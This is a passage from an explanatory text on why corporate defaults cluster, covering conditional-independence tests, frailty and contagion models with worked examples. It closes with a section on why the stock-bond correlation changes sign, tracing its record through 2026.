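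Drifting models avoid part of this problem. Gubbels and Lucas estimated theirs on data that ended before the Covid crash, and it still picked up the jump in correlation when the crash came, though only after the returns had started to show it. An investor who needs to prepare beforehand can add a more severe regime to a model by hand, but she will have to base its probability and correlations on her own judgement or the history of other markets.

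## Do observable conditions explain why companies default in clusters?

In 2002, the rating agency Moody's recorded a corporate default rate of 3%, more than twice the long-run average. Telecommunications companies made up 31% of the defaulters. As Kramer and Löffler (2010) point out in *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence*, many people in the market had expected a bad year. The American economy was coming out of a recession, companies still had heavy debts, and share prices had fallen a long way. A lender who tracks such observable conditions can treat the rest of each borrower's risk as independent of other borrowers' only if the conditions fully explain why defaults cluster. Otherwise, a lender who assumes independence will hold too little capital for the worst years.

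### Defaults that share one factor

The simplest model of clustered defaults is the one behind the Basel formula in the first section. The value of each company's assets depends on the state of the economy, Z, and on the company's own luck, ε:

asset value = √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) ε.

Z and ε follow standard bell curves, and ρ is the correlation between any two companies' assets. A company defaults if its asset value is below Φ⁻¹(p), where p is its average default probability and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Once Z is known, only the company's own luck is uncertain, and the default probability becomes

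Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ Z) / √(1 − ρ)].

This is the Basel formula with Z free to vary. The table uses a p of 2% and a ρ of 0.2.

| State of the economy | Default probability |
|---|---|
| Only 10% of years are better | 0.2% |
| Median year | 1.1% |
| Only 10% of years are worse | 4.9% |
| Only 1% of years are worse | 12.9% |
| Only 0.1% of years are worse | 22.6% |

A bank with 1,000 such loans, each with a 2% default probability, would have about 11 defaults in a median year and about 226 in a one-in-a-thousand year, even though ρ never changes. If the loans were independent, the bank would have only about 35 defaults in a one-in-a-thousand year.

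The probability that two of these companies both default is 0.11%, compared with 0.04% if they were independent. The correlation between their defaults is therefore only about 0.04, much lower than ρ, so the bank can have very bad years even when the correlation between defaults is low.

Some banks base their capital on models in which shared factors account for all the correlation between defaults. *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) cites the work of Oldrich Vasicek and Michael Gordy as examples. But the shared factor Z stands for everything that borrowers have in common, measurable or not. To find out whether measurable conditions are enough to explain the clustering, researchers need to link each company's risk to data on those conditions.

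### Default intensity and the doubly stochastic assumption

They do this with the default intensity, the expected rate at which a company defaults given what is known at that moment. A company with an intensity of 6% a year has about a 0.5% chance of defaulting in the next month. Das and colleagues used intensities from an earlier model with four inputs:

- the company's distance to default, which is roughly the number of standard deviations by which its assets exceed its debts
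- the return on its shares over the past year
- the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills
- the return on the S&P 500 share index over the past year.

The intensity is an exponential function of these inputs, so a given change in one of them multiplies the intensity by a fixed factor. Nielsen (2011) later re-estimated the model in *Essays on Correlation Modelling* and found that one extra standard deviation of distance to default cuts the intensity by 57% if the other inputs stay the same.

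Under the doubly stochastic assumption, defaults are independent once the paths of all the intensities are known. The assumption is called doubly stochastic because the intensities move randomly, often together, and whether each company defaults given its intensity is also random. This is the same conditional independence as before, with the history of every company's intensity in place of the single factor Z.

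Lando and Nielsen (2008) asked in a conference presentation, *Correlation in corporate defaults*, whether defaults are more like asthma or the flu. Pollution causes more asthma attacks across a whole city, but one person's attack doesn't cause another's. The flu, however, spreads from person to person. The doubly stochastic assumption treats defaults like asthma, with default intensities reflecting the level of pollution.

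### A clock that runs faster in bad times

Das and colleagues tested the assumption by changing how they measured time. They added up the intensities of all surviving companies and used the total to define a new unit of time, the period in which one default was expected. For example, 1,000 companies with an average intensity of 0.6% a year should produce six defaults a year, so one unit lasts two months. If a recession raises the average intensity to 2.4%, one unit lasts about two weeks.

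If the intensities are right and the doubly stochastic assumption holds, the recession speeds up the clock exactly as much as it speeds up defaults. Defaults then follow a Poisson process on the new clock, meaning that they arrive independently and at a constant average rate. The number of defaults in each bin of c units should have a mean and variance of c. A larger variance means that some bins have too many defaults and others too few.

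The data cover 2,770 American non-financial companies from January 1979 to October 2004, with 495 defaults. The intensities implied 471 defaults, so they were about right on average, but the variance was too high for every bin size.

| Bin size (expected defaults) | Number of bins | Variance if the assumptions hold | Actual variance | Extra correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 230 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.01 |
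| 4 | 116 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 77 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 58 | 8.0 | 14.9 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 46 | 10.0 | 20.1 | 0.04 |

For each bin size, a variance this high would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The fullest quarter of the bins also held more defaults than expected. At bin size 10, they averaged 16.1 defaults, compared with 13.7 in simulated Poisson data.

The excess grows from about 40% for the smallest bins to 100% for the largest. For every bin size except size 2, a bin with many defaults also tended to be followed by another bin with many defaults. Both patterns suggest that the intensities leave out something that changes slowly, such as a part of the business cycle. A slow influence has little effect within a short bin but builds up over a long one.

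The last column of the table measures the clustering that the intensities leave unexplained. Das and colleagues simulated defaults from the estimated intensities, linked the companies with a Gaussian copula, and found that correlations between 0.01 and 0.04 reproduced the average number of defaults in the fullest quarter of the bins. An earlier study, which did not first remove the effect of changing intensities, had estimated correlations of 0.144 for companies in different sectors and 0.197 for companies in the same sector. Das and colleagues call the comparison rough, but it suggests that changes in the intensities account for most of the correlation.

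The gaps between successive defaults support the same conclusion. In ordinary time, scaled to the same average gap, their variance was 4.15, compared with 0.89 for a Poisson process. On the new clock it was 1.17, so the change of clock removed about nine tenths of the excess over the Poisson figure. Economic conditions don't explain all of this reduction, because the clock also speeds up when the data contain more companies, and the number of companies changed a lot over the period.

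Even a small remaining correlation matters for large losses. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans, each with a 2% chance of default given everything the bank can observe. If the defaults are independent, about 3% of the loans fail in the worst case in a hundred. If the remaining correlation is 0.04, about 5% fail.

### Dependent defaults or wrong intensities?

The test can fail either because defaults are dependent even given the true intensities or because the estimated intensities are wrong. In the first section's shared-state example, an analyst who assigned each company a 4.8% risk every year would find that they default together more often than independence implies, and might wrongly conclude that one default causes the other.

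Das and colleagues made clear that they were testing both hypotheses at once. Their intensities ranked companies well by risk, but a model can do that and still miss a rise in risk that affects every company, so they looked for missing economic variables. More defaults than expected occurred after weak growth in industrial production, while GDP growth added nothing significant. When they added industrial production to the model and repeated all the tests, the results hardly changed, and the extra correlation needed was the same for every bin size.

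Lando and Nielsen (2010), in the published version of *Correlation in corporate defaults*, used a different set of variables and could no longer reject the combined hypothesis. Nielsen's thesis contains an extended version of the paper, based on 2,557 American industrial companies and 370 defaults from 1982 to 2005. The new model keeps the two share-return variables and distance to default. It replaces the Treasury bill rate with the gap between ten-year and one-year Treasury rates, and adds industrial production and three facts about each company:

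- its quick ratio, which is cash, short-term investments and money owed by customers, divided by debts due soon
- the share of its debt that is short-term
- the size of its assets in its accounts.

All the new variables were statistically significant. With the other variables held fixed, default intensity is about 19% higher when industrial growth is three percentage points lower. Companies that rely on short-term debt or have few liquid assets are also riskier. Surprisingly, a higher return on the S&P 500 goes with more defaults, but the model also includes each company's own share return, so a company whose shares stayed flat while the market rose had done badly compared with others. The coefficients describe such combinations of variables, so they shouldn't be read as each variable's separate effect.

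Lando and Nielsen also ran the tests with the four original variables on their own data, to check that different data had not caused the different result. The next table gives the probability, if both hypotheses were true, of a variance at least as high as the one found.

| Bin size | Original study | Original variables, new data | New variables, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 0.0001 | 0.110 | 0.324 |
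| 4 | 0.0008 | 0.021 | 0.377 |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 0.013 | 0.406 |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.113 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.037 |

They used eight other tests and six bin sizes. Of the 54 results, 30 rejected the original variables at the 5% level and only one rejected the new ones. The better result for the new variables isn't simply due to weak tests, because the same tests rejected the original variables on the same data.

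The data still made some difference. With the original variables, the evidence against the combined hypothesis is weaker in the new data at every bin size, and at size 2 it is no longer significant. Lando and Nielsen left out some defaults that the original study had added from other sources, and they counted only the first default when two companies with the same parent defaulted within a month of each other. Both choices could have removed some short bursts of defaults.

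The new variables may not remove all the clustering either. With 370 defaults there are only about 37 bins of size 10, so the test rejects at the 5% level only if the variance is at least about 40% too high. The probability of 0.037 in the last row implies that the variance is roughly 45% too high. That is much less than the 100% in the original study, but it occurs at the bin size where an omitted influence that changes slowly would show up most clearly.

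### Would the model have worked at the time?

Lando and Nielsen estimated their model on the same defaults they used to test it, and they chose its variables after trying many others, including unemployment and the oil price. A model built this way can fit past defaults better than it would have predicted them. Darrell Duffie, a co-author of the original study, discussed the work at the conference where it was presented. In his slides, *Correlation in Corporate Defaults* (2008), he credited Lando and Nielsen with finding significant new variables and listed performance on new data as one of the next things to examine.

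Kramer and Löffler did this with 2,760 companies and 414 defaults. They predicted each month's defaults with a model estimated on only the previous five years. They also adjusted for the day of the month, because more than half of all defaults occurred around the 1st and the 15th, when most bond payments fall due. A model that ignores this will show small clusters that have nothing to do with links between companies.

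With both changes, most tests no longer rejected the combined hypothesis, but a test based on the gaps between defaults still did. Kramer and Löffler attribute that rejection to the model predicting roughly 15% too many defaults overall, rather than to clustering. The choice of variables mattered less than before, but Lando and Nielsen's economic variables still helped.

These results make it less likely that Lando and Nielsen's finding comes from fitting the past too closely. But updating the estimates every month can also help a model pass the test when none of its variables explains a rise in defaults. If something unmeasured raises defaults for several years, the estimates will gradually adjust to the higher number of recent defaults.

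### What a passed test leaves open

Lando and Nielsen also showed that defaults can pass the test without being conditionally independent. By a mathematical result from 1971, defaults form a Poisson process on the new clock whenever the clock uses the true total intensity and no two companies default at exactly the same moment. This holds even if one company's default raises the intensities of others, because the clock speeds up as soon as those intensities rise.

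They demonstrated this with a simulation of 2,000 companies over 24 years. Half began with a good credit rating and an intensity of 0.1% a year, and half with a poor rating and an intensity of 1%. Whenever a poorly rated company defaulted, 1% of the well-rated companies immediately dropped to the poor rating. Defaults were therefore contagious by design, yet none of the tests rejected the combined hypothesis. The test mainly checks whether the intensities are right. Duffie accepted in his slides that it is poor at detecting other channels of dependence.

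The exchange between the two groups establishes that observable conditions account for much of the clustering. How much clustering is left depends on how well the model measures each company's risk, and with a few hundred defaults it is hard to tell a small remainder from none. Omitting an observable variable affects the test in the same way as an unobservable one, so the leftover clustering can't by itself show that there is a hidden shared factor or that one default causes another.

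Explaining defaults with conditions at the time is also much easier for a bank than predicting losses a year ahead. The tests use intensities updated every month as share prices and the economy change, but a bank has to set its capital before it knows those changes. Even if the doubly stochastic assumption is exactly right, the bank still needs a model of how the conditions move together, and Nielsen warns that this model must include any effect that defaults have on other companies' conditions.

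## Is the unexplained clustering a hidden common cause, or does one default cause the next?

Defaults may still cluster after a lender has allowed for share prices, interest rates and other observable conditions. Companies may share a risk that nobody has measured, which economists call frailty, or one company's default may cause others, which they call contagion. (For stock markets, contagion meant a strengthening of links.) A bank needs enough capital for bad years whichever explanation is right, but a government deciding whether to rescue a failing company needs to know which one applies.

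### A factor that nobody observes

Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009), in *Frailty Correlated Default*, added a hidden factor to the model that Das and colleagues had tested. They used nearly the same data: 2,793 American non-financial companies from January 1979 to March 2004, with 496 defaults in 402,434 company-months. In their model, the logarithm of a company's default intensity is a sum:

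log λ = constant + effects of observable conditions + ηY.

The observable conditions are the four that Das and colleagues used. Y is the hidden factor, which is the same for every company, and η sets how strongly it affects them. Because the terms add up in the logarithm of the intensity, a rise in Y multiplies every company's intensity by the same number.

Y moves randomly but tends to return to zero:

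dY = −κY dt + dB.

Here dB is a normally distributed shock and κ is the speed of return. The estimated η is 0.125, so shocks give the hidden factor's effect a volatility of 12.5% a month, or 43.3% a year. The estimated κ is 0.018 a month, which means half of a shock fades in a little over three years, although the estimate of κ is imprecise.

Analysts can infer the level of Y from how much faster or slower defaults arrive than observable conditions predict. Suppose these conditions predict ten defaults in a quarter, and there is a 10% chance that a hidden factor has doubled every company's default intensity. By Bayes' rule, that probability rises to 57% if 18 companies default and falls to about 0.5% if only ten do. Duffie and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for a factor that can take any value and changes over time.

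They found that defaults were persistently higher than expected from 1986 to 1991 and persistently lower in the mid-1990s. In 2001, the hidden factor made defaults about three times as likely as it had in 1995. At the best-fitting parameter values, the default record was about 80,000 times as probable with the hidden factor as without it.

These estimates benefit from hindsight. The model's estimate of the hidden factor for January 2000 is lower when it uses only the data available then than when it uses data to 2004, because the surge of defaults in 2001 suggested that hidden risk had already been higher than it had seemed. A bank using the model in 2000 would therefore have underestimated the danger, though by less than a bank that ignored frailty.

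Duffie and colleagues say the hidden factor may stand for things such as faulty accounting, an overlooked change in bankruptcy law or a shared shortage of cash. In their example from the subprime mortgage crisis, most models of mortgage losses left out how well brokers and borrowers had documented the borrowers' finances. If the documents were too optimistic for one borrower in a pool, they were probably too optimistic for many others. The next extreme loss could come from a different omitted factor, so Duffie and colleagues recommend allowing for one even when nobody can name it.

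### One set of companies, three kinds of hidden risk

To see how much the hidden factor matters for a lender, Duffie and colleagues calculated how many of the 1,813 companies in their data that were active in January 1998 might default over the next five years. They used three versions of the model. In the fitted version, all companies share one hidden factor throughout. In the second, the companies share its uncertain starting level, but each company's factor then moves separately. In the third, each company has its own factor from the start.

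| Hidden factor | 95th percentile of defaults | 99th percentile of defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Shared throughout | 216 | 265 |
| Shared starting level only | 180 | 204 |
| Separate for each company | 144 | 150 |

Each company's default probability is the same in all three versions, so the expected number of defaults is also the same. A bank could therefore estimate every company's default probability correctly and still underestimate its one-in-a-hundred loss by 115 defaults.

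The middle row shows the effect of not knowing the current level of risk. If the hidden factor is higher than the lender thinks, every loan in the portfolio is riskier than she thinks. Her uncertainty about the factor therefore makes the defaults correlated from her point of view, even if the companies share no further shocks. This uncertainty raises the 99th percentile from 150 to 204, and shared shocks over the next five years then raise it further to 265, so the two effects are similar in size.

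The actual number of defaults was 195. The probability of at least that many was about one in eleven with a shared factor, between one in 20 and one in 100 with only a shared starting level, and far lower still with separate factors. The result is strong evidence against separate factors but only mild evidence against a shared starting level alone. These probabilities aren't true forecasts, because the parameters come from data that include the defaults of 1998 to 2002.

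Allowing for uncertainty in the parameters raises the 99th percentile from 265 to 275. This increase is small, but it grows for more extreme losses.

According to the paper's abstract, conventional loss estimates are too low by "a full order of magnitude". In this experiment, the shared factor multiplies the 99th percentile by about 1.8. A tenfold error is plausible for the probability of a very large loss, but not for the size of the loss.

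A test on yearly defaults from 1980 to 2003 gives broader support. Without the hidden factor, the number of defaults in 1994 was below the 1st percentile of the model's predictions, and the numbers in 1990 and 2001 were above the 99.9th. The model also predicted too many or too few defaults for several years in a row. With the hidden factor, the results were spread fairly evenly across the percentiles, and there was no significant sign of persistent errors. The factor did not improve the model's predictions of which companies would default, because it affects all companies alike and so changes the predicted total but hardly changes their ranking by risk.

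This shows that the four observable conditions leave out something that affects many companies, but not that the missing part is a hidden cause. Duffie and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot include contagion, such as the effect of the car parts maker Delphi's 2005 bankruptcy on the prospects of General Motors.

### When each default raises the risk of others

In a self-exciting model, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. According to *A contagion process with self-exciting jumps in credit risk applications* (2022), Jarrow and Yu began with a model in which one company's default increases a business partner's default intensity. Later researchers extended the idea to whole economies. In *Default clustering in large portfolios* (2011), Giesecke and Spiliopoulos let a company's default intensity depend on its own circumstances, a risk common to all companies,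 and past defaults.

Giesecke and Kim (2009), in *Systemic Risk*, give a simple version for the total number of defaults, which they fitted to American data from 1987 to 2008:

λ(t) = exp(βX) + Σ νₙ e^(−κ(t − tₙ)).

Here λ(t) is the expected number of defaults per year in the whole economy. The first term depends on observable conditions, X, and the second adds up the effects of past defaults. A default at time tₙ raises λ by νₙ, and this effect fades at rate κ (not the same κ as in the frailty model). The increase νₙ grows with the logarithm of the defaulting company's debt.

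Suppose observable conditions alone would produce 20 defaults a year. Each default raises the rate by two a year, and this effect decays at a rate κ of four a year, so half of it is gone in about two months. Each default then directly causes 2/4 = 0.5 further defaults on average. Those cause 0.25 more, and so on, for a total of two defaults including the first. The economy therefore averages 40 defaults a year instead of 20, and they come in bursts. Over long periods, the variance of the number of defaults is four times its mean, whereas the two would be equal if defaults were independent.

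### Why default dates can't easily distinguish them

When Das and colleagues divided time into bins with ten expected defaults each, the number of defaults per bin had a variance of about 20 instead of ten. Contagion could explain this if each default directly caused about 0.3 others within a short time. A hidden factor could also explain it if it typically made default intensities about 32% higher or lower than average from one bin to another. The variance alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

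Contagion that fades within weeks should produce short bursts of defaults, while a hidden factor that lasts for years should produce long runs of months with many defaults. Das and colleagues found that bins with many defaults tended to follow one another, which fits a slow factor better than fast contagion. But contagion can also be slow, for instance if a supplier fails a year after losing its main customer.

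Exact default dates are of limited help in telling the two explanations apart, because an analyst learns about the hidden factor from each default. In the earlier example, there was a 10% chance that a hidden factor had doubled every intensity. A single default doubles the odds of this, so the probability rises to 18%, and the analyst's estimate of every other company's intensity immediately jumps by about 7%. If no more defaults follow, the estimate gradually falls. A self-exciting model produces the same jump and decline, although in this example no default has harmed any other company. Giesecke and Kim accept that their second term captures both effects and do not try to separate them.

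### Learning from Enron

*Model risk on credit risk* (2015) describes frailty as the "Enron effect". When dubious accounting at Enron, an energy company, came to light, estimates of default risk changed for many companies in other industries and regions, most of which probably had no direct business link with Enron. Lenders had learned from its failure that published accounts were less reliable than they had thought, so companies that had looked safe no longer did. The faulty accounts would have been just as dangerous if Enron had survived and nobody had found out.

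A direct business loss is different. *Financial Mathematics ’08*, a conference report on an early study of default clustering, gives the examples of a failing carmaker that brings down its suppliers and of Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse put many companies with Lehman contracts at risk. If Lehman had survived, those companies would not have suffered these losses. (Losses can also spread between companies that have no contracts with each other, when forced selling pushes down the prices of assets they both own.)

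One default can also cause another through what investors learn from it. In *Discussion of "Exploring the sources of loan default clustering using survival analysis with frailty"*, a set of conference slides, Schwenkler (2021) explains that researchers first treated frailty as a statistical residual but now often interpret it as contagion through information. Investors see one company fail, conclude that others may be in trouble and become less willing to finance them. A sound company that has to renew its loans every few months could then fail. The first default would have caused the second, even if the two companies had never done business with each other.

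A failure like Enron's can both reveal an existing risk and create a new one, and the two effects are hard to separate using prices. Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Helwege, in *Is Credit Event Risk Priced?*, show that if investors' beliefs are fragile, bonds can carry a sizeable premium for contagion risk even when actual contagion between defaults is small. A fall in the prices of other companies' bonds after a default shows that investors are worried, but it is weak evidence of how many more companies will fail.

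### How strong is the evidence for contagion?

*Exploring the sources of default clustering* (Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler, 2018) is the most direct attempt to include every source. In its model of American defaults, a company's default intensity depends on observable conditions, a hidden factor and other companies' past defaults. Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler rejected the hypothesis that observable conditions and the hidden factor are enough to explain the clustering, and they found strong evidence that contagion is a significant source. Once the model included all three, the remaining clustering was insignificant.

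In Schwenkler's summary of the forecasts, models without frailty tended to understate risk, while models without contagion gave too wide a range of outcomes. The range was probably too wide because the hidden factor in those models has to account for bursts of defaults that contagion would otherwise explain, so its estimated volatility is too high. This would more than offset the narrowing expected from leaving out a source of clustering.

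Duffie and colleagues' frailty model passed their own tests but fails this one. This may be because they checked yearly totals, in which a burst of defaults lasting a few weeks is hard to see.

The finding of contagion still depends on how freely the hidden factor can move. In an earlier version of Azizpour and colleagues' model, the factor can only change gradually. If a sudden shock hit many companies at once and no observable variable captured it, the model might treat the resulting defaults as contagion. The finding also depends on which observable variables are included. When Lando and Nielsen used new variables, most of the clustering that Das and colleagues had found disappeared.

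Berentsen, Bulla and colleagues (2022) gave the hidden part of the risk more freedom in *Modelling clusters of corporate defaults*. They studied monthly counts of American defaults with a model that can switch between two hidden regimes. Their preprint, *Modelling corporate defaults* (2018), gives the equation for the expected number of defaults, λ:

log λₜ = d + a log λₜ₋₁ + b log(Nₜ₋₁ + 1) + βXₜ.

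Nₜ₋₁ is the number of defaults in the previous month, Xₜ contains economic and financial conditions, and a positive b suggests contagion. If b is 0.3, for example, nine defaults last month instead of four would increase this month's expected number by 23%. The parameters can differ between the regimes, so the general level of risk can jump even when no measured condition changes.

Allowing for two regimes reduced the estimated contagion, which appeared in only one of them. Part of the contagion estimated by simpler models was therefore probably due to an unmeasured change in conditions. Some of the remaining contagion could be too, since two regimes only roughly describe everything that may affect companies. But a long chain of contagious defaults could look like a separate regime, and the model would then underestimate contagion.

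### What do annual counts hide?

Many long records of defaults give only the number per year. Mori (2026), in *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts*, asked whether contagion leaves any trace in such data. He compared three models:

- The shared-state model is the one behind the Basel formula.
- In the cumulative model, each initial default has a separate chance of infecting each other company, so more initial defaults cause more contagion.
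- In the threshold model, a single infectious default exposes every company that is not immune, and further infectious defaults add nothing.

Mori first applied these models to 200 companies, each with a 2% chance of default, and set the correlation between any two companies' defaults to 0.08 in every model. The threshold model can meet these conditions with frequent small outbreaks or rare large ones, so it appears three times in the table.

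| Source of dependence | 99th percentile of defaults | Average in years at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared state | 40 | 56 |
| Cumulative contagion | 33 | 38 |
| Threshold contagion, in 17% of years | 29 | 31 |
| Threshold contagion, in 7% of years | 38 | 40 |
| Threshold contagion, in 1% of years | 70 | 79 |

If defaults were independent, the 99th percentile would be nine. All the models in the table give much higher figures, but these figures vary widely even though the models have the same default probability and correlation. A lender who knew both exactly would still not know whether to prepare for 29 defaults or 70.

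Mori then fitted the models to actual annual default counts. When he treated every year as a draw from the same distribution, the shared-state model fitted best. When he let the underlying default probability in the contagion models vary between years, these changes explained most of the variance. Cumulative contagion still had a small but persistent effect, but he could no longer distinguish threshold contagion from changing conditions.

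This is evidence that changing conditions matter more than contagion for the ordinary variation in annual defaults, but it isn't good evidence that contagion is harmless. Threshold contagion, which we can't identify from annual counts, produced the largest losses in the table. If a large outbreak happens only once a century, a record of a few decades will probably contain none.

### What evidence could separate them?

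Data on business links would help most in telling the two explanations apart. If direct losses cause contagion, companies that sold to the defaulter or lent it money should suffer more than similar companies that did not. If lenders are learning about a hidden risk, the companies affected should be those that resemble the defaulter, for example in their accounting practices, whether or not they did business with it. Schwenkler notes that such data are hard to get, and points to his own recent attempt to extract them from news reports.

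Companies that trade with each other often share an industry, a region or a lender, so even with good network data, a shared cause can look like contagion. Herculano (2018), in *The role of contagion in the transmission of financial stress*, estimated a network model of American banks that controls for shocks to the economy and to individual banks. He attributed about 35% of the banks' distress to the condition of their peers. If linked banks also had similar loans whose quality nobody had measured, some of this 35% would come from a shared cause.

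Researchers face the opposite problem when they allow for many hidden factors. In his slides, Schwenkler discusses a study of loans to small and medium-sized Mexican companies. The study improved its predictions by using different hidden factors for loans from different groups of banks. Schwenkler asks how much such detailed factors may be capturing network effects. A factor shared by only a few companies could reflect either a common weakness or a chain of losses among them.

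Timing can also help distinguish learning from direct losses. Enron's accounting problems became public in October 2001, and it filed for bankruptcy in December. A rise in the estimated risk of unrelated companies before the filing would point to learning, because Enron had not yet defaulted. Failures among its creditors after the filing would point more to direct losses.

The best cases for testing contagion would be companies that fail for reasons specific to them, such as a fire at their only factory. If their suppliers failed later, that would be fairly clear evidence of contagion, because the failures would have no shared cause and lenders would learn little about other companies from the fire. Such cases are rare, however, and a supplier may not fail until many months later.

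The size of the failed company is a weaker clue. In Duffie and colleagues' model, a small company's default reveals as much about the hidden factor as a large one's, while direct losses should be larger when the company owed more. But in practice, lenders may also learn more from a large failure, since they had probably examined the company more carefully and still missed the problem.

### Rescues and loan portfolios

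In the self-exciting example, each default leads to one more on average, so preventing one would also save another company. If the clustering came purely from a hidden cause, a rescue would save only the company that received it, and the government would do more good by addressing the cause, such as by enforcing accounting rules. If sound companies are losing access to credit because lenders can't tell which companies are sound, reliable audits or temporary loans could help more than rescuing the company that failed first.

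Giesecke and Kim suggest that fear of spillovers was central to the American government's decision to rescue the insurer AIG in 2008. For such a decision, how the company is linked to others matters more than the average amount of contagion. Aït-Sahalia, Laeven and Pelizzon (2014), in *Mutual Excitation in Eurozone Sovereign CDS*, applied a self-exciting model to the market for insurance against defaults by eurozone governments. In their model, a shock in one country can make further shocks more likely there and in other countries. If the model is right, a rescue does the most good in a country whose troubles would spread most.

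A bank can limit its exposure to direct contagion by not lending to both a carmaker and its main suppliers. Neither this nor making more loans to unconnected companies does much against a hidden factor that affects every borrower. To protect itself against that factor, the bank would have to lend less or hold more capital.

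## Why does the correlation between stocks and bonds change sign?

Many savers hold government bonds to cushion falls in the stock market, often in a "60/40 portfolio" of 60% stocks and 40% bonds. From about 2000 to 2020, American government bonds (Treasuries) usually rose when stocks fell, so this mix lost much less in a crash than stocks alone. In 2022, both fell. The correlations between stock markets in earlier sections were positive in calm times and in crises, and the dispute was about how much they rose. The correlation between stocks and bonds, by contrast, can switch from negative to positive, and bonds then tend to add to losses when stocks fall.

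### What moves the two prices?

An ordinary government bond pays fixed sums on fixed dates. Its yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until the final payment, so a higher yield means a lower price. If a bond makes a single payment in ten years and its yield rises by one percentage point, its price falls by roughly 9%. A stock is a claim on a company's future profits, which have no fixed size.

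Four things account for most movements in these prices:

- Higher expected profits raise stock prices. They often lower bond prices, because a stronger economy tends to push interest rates up.
- A higher real interest rate (the rate after inflation) makes any future payment worth less today, so it hurts both.
- Higher inflation reduces what a bond's fixed payments will buy. Its effect on stocks depends on why prices are rising, since companies can often charge more too.
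- A higher risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk, lowers stock prices. It can move bond prices either way, depending on whether investors regard bonds as safe.

Campbell and Ammer's *What Moves the Stock and Bond Markets* splits American stock and bond returns since the Second World War into parts due to different kinds of news. News about future stock returns in excess of those on safe assets drove most of the movement in stocks, while news about inflation drove most of the movement in ten-year bonds. The correlation therefore depends heavily on whether bad news about inflation coincides with bad news for stocks.

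### Two shocks and two signs

Suppose that only two kinds of shock move prices. A demand shock, d, is a burst of spending that raises profits but also raises inflation and interest rates. An adverse supply shock, u, such as a jump in the price of oil, raises inflation while cutting profits. The returns are

stock return = d − u

bond return = −0.5d − 0.5u.

A demand shock moves stocks and bonds in opposite directions, and a supply shock moves them in the same direction. If the two shocks are unrelated, the correlation between the returns is

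[Var(u) − Var(d)] / [Var(u) + Var(d)].

| | Mostly demand shocks | Mostly supply shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of demand shocks | 4 | 1 |
| Variance of supply shocks | 1 | 4 |
| Volatility of stocks | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Volatility of bonds | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Correlation | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Volatility of a 60/40 portfolio | 1.13 | 1.65 |

The correlation changes sign even though stocks and bonds each respond to every shock exactly as before. The portfolio becomes 46% more volatile, while the volatility of each asset stays the same.

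In Forbes and Rigobon's formula, larger shocks in one market strengthen a correlation but can't change its sign. The correlation between stocks and bonds depends on the relative size of the two kinds of shock, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

If half of an investor's records came from each regime, the correlation over the whole period would be zero. She might conclude that stocks and bonds are unrelated, even though they are strongly related in each half. The two companies in the first section had the opposite pattern, with no correlation within calm or crisis years but a positive one over all years.

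### The record since 1965

Roncalli (2025), in *Rethinking the Stock-Bond Correlation*, calculated the correlation between American stocks and bonds over rolling four-year windows of monthly returns. It averaged 0.31 from 1965 to the stock market bust of 2000, and −0.33 afterwards. If we treat these averages as correlations over the whole of each period, the gap between them is about eight times its standard error. This change is much clearer than the rise in correlation between American and British shares in bear markets, which could easily have been due to chance. In the two-shock model, a rise in the share of variance due to demand shocks from about one third to two thirds would be enough to produce it.

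In *Bond-Stock Comovements*, Campbell, Pflueger and Viceira (2026) found the same change of sign around 2000 in daily returns from the United States and Britain, and negative values afterward in the eurozone too. They measured the β of bonds relative to stocks, which always has the same sign as the correlation.

Roncalli describes a positive correlation as the historical norm and the negative correlation after 2000 as an exception. He finds only two other exceptions since the early twentieth century, both brief, after the crash of 1929 and after the Second World War. Šikić (2025), in *The Breakdown of the Classic Portfolio Hedge*, attributes a similar finding to Molenaar, Sénéchal and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence on the Stock–Bond Correlation*. By his summary, correlations averaged around 0.3 from the early twentieth century to the 1960s but were negative during the Great Depression.

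Šikić also calculated the correlation between daily returns on American stocks and long-term Treasuries for each year from 2007 to 2023. It was negative every year through 2021 and positive in 2022 and 2023. A 60/40 index from the research company Morningstar lost 15.3% in 2022 and did not recover until June 2025, as the Finnish investment site SalkunRakentaja reported in *IMF* (2026). According to Morningstar, this was the only downturn in 150 years that was worse for a 60/40 portfolio than for one made up only of stocks.

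### Did the correlation turn positive again in 2026?

By late 2025, bonds seemed to be starting to hedge stocks again. Koesterich (2025), in *Bonds Starting to Offer More Diversification*, reported that the correlation between daily stock and bond returns had been close to zero for much of the previous two years and had recently become slightly negative. He manages funds at BlackRock that hold both assets.

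Other measures give very different results. Roncalli's American figure for December 2024 is 0.62, and the insurer Allianz, in *When bonds stop hedging equities*, puts the correlation since mid-2022 at 0.77. The choice of window probably explains much of the disagreement. A four-year window ending in December 2024 includes all of 2022, while a one-year window doesn't. Monthly returns can also move together when daily ones do not, for example if slowly rising interest rates push down both stock and bond prices over a year.

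In *Stock bond correlation will become positive again in 2026* (October 2025), the consultancy Oxford Economics predicted that the correlation would not stay negative. It argued that markets were expecting too many interest rate cuts, and that supply shocks, geopolitical risk and more active government spending would push the correlation back up.

Events in early 2026 fitted this forecast. In January, trade tensions caused American stocks, Treasuries and the dollar to fall together, as MSCI's *Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes. After war with Iran began on 28 February, oil prices jumped, and stocks and longer-term government bonds fell together in the United States, Britain, Japan and the euro area, according to the IMF.

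The rest of the year fitted it less well. According to Asianet Newsable's *Stocks Have Ignored 5% Treasury Yields*, the ten-year Treasury yield climbed to 5.36% in October, its highest since 2002, while stocks held up. In November, stocks fell sharply and bonds gained. Asianet Newsable's *The Weekly Spread* reports that the ten-year yield dropped about 0.2 percentage points in the week to 20 November, as technology shares sank.

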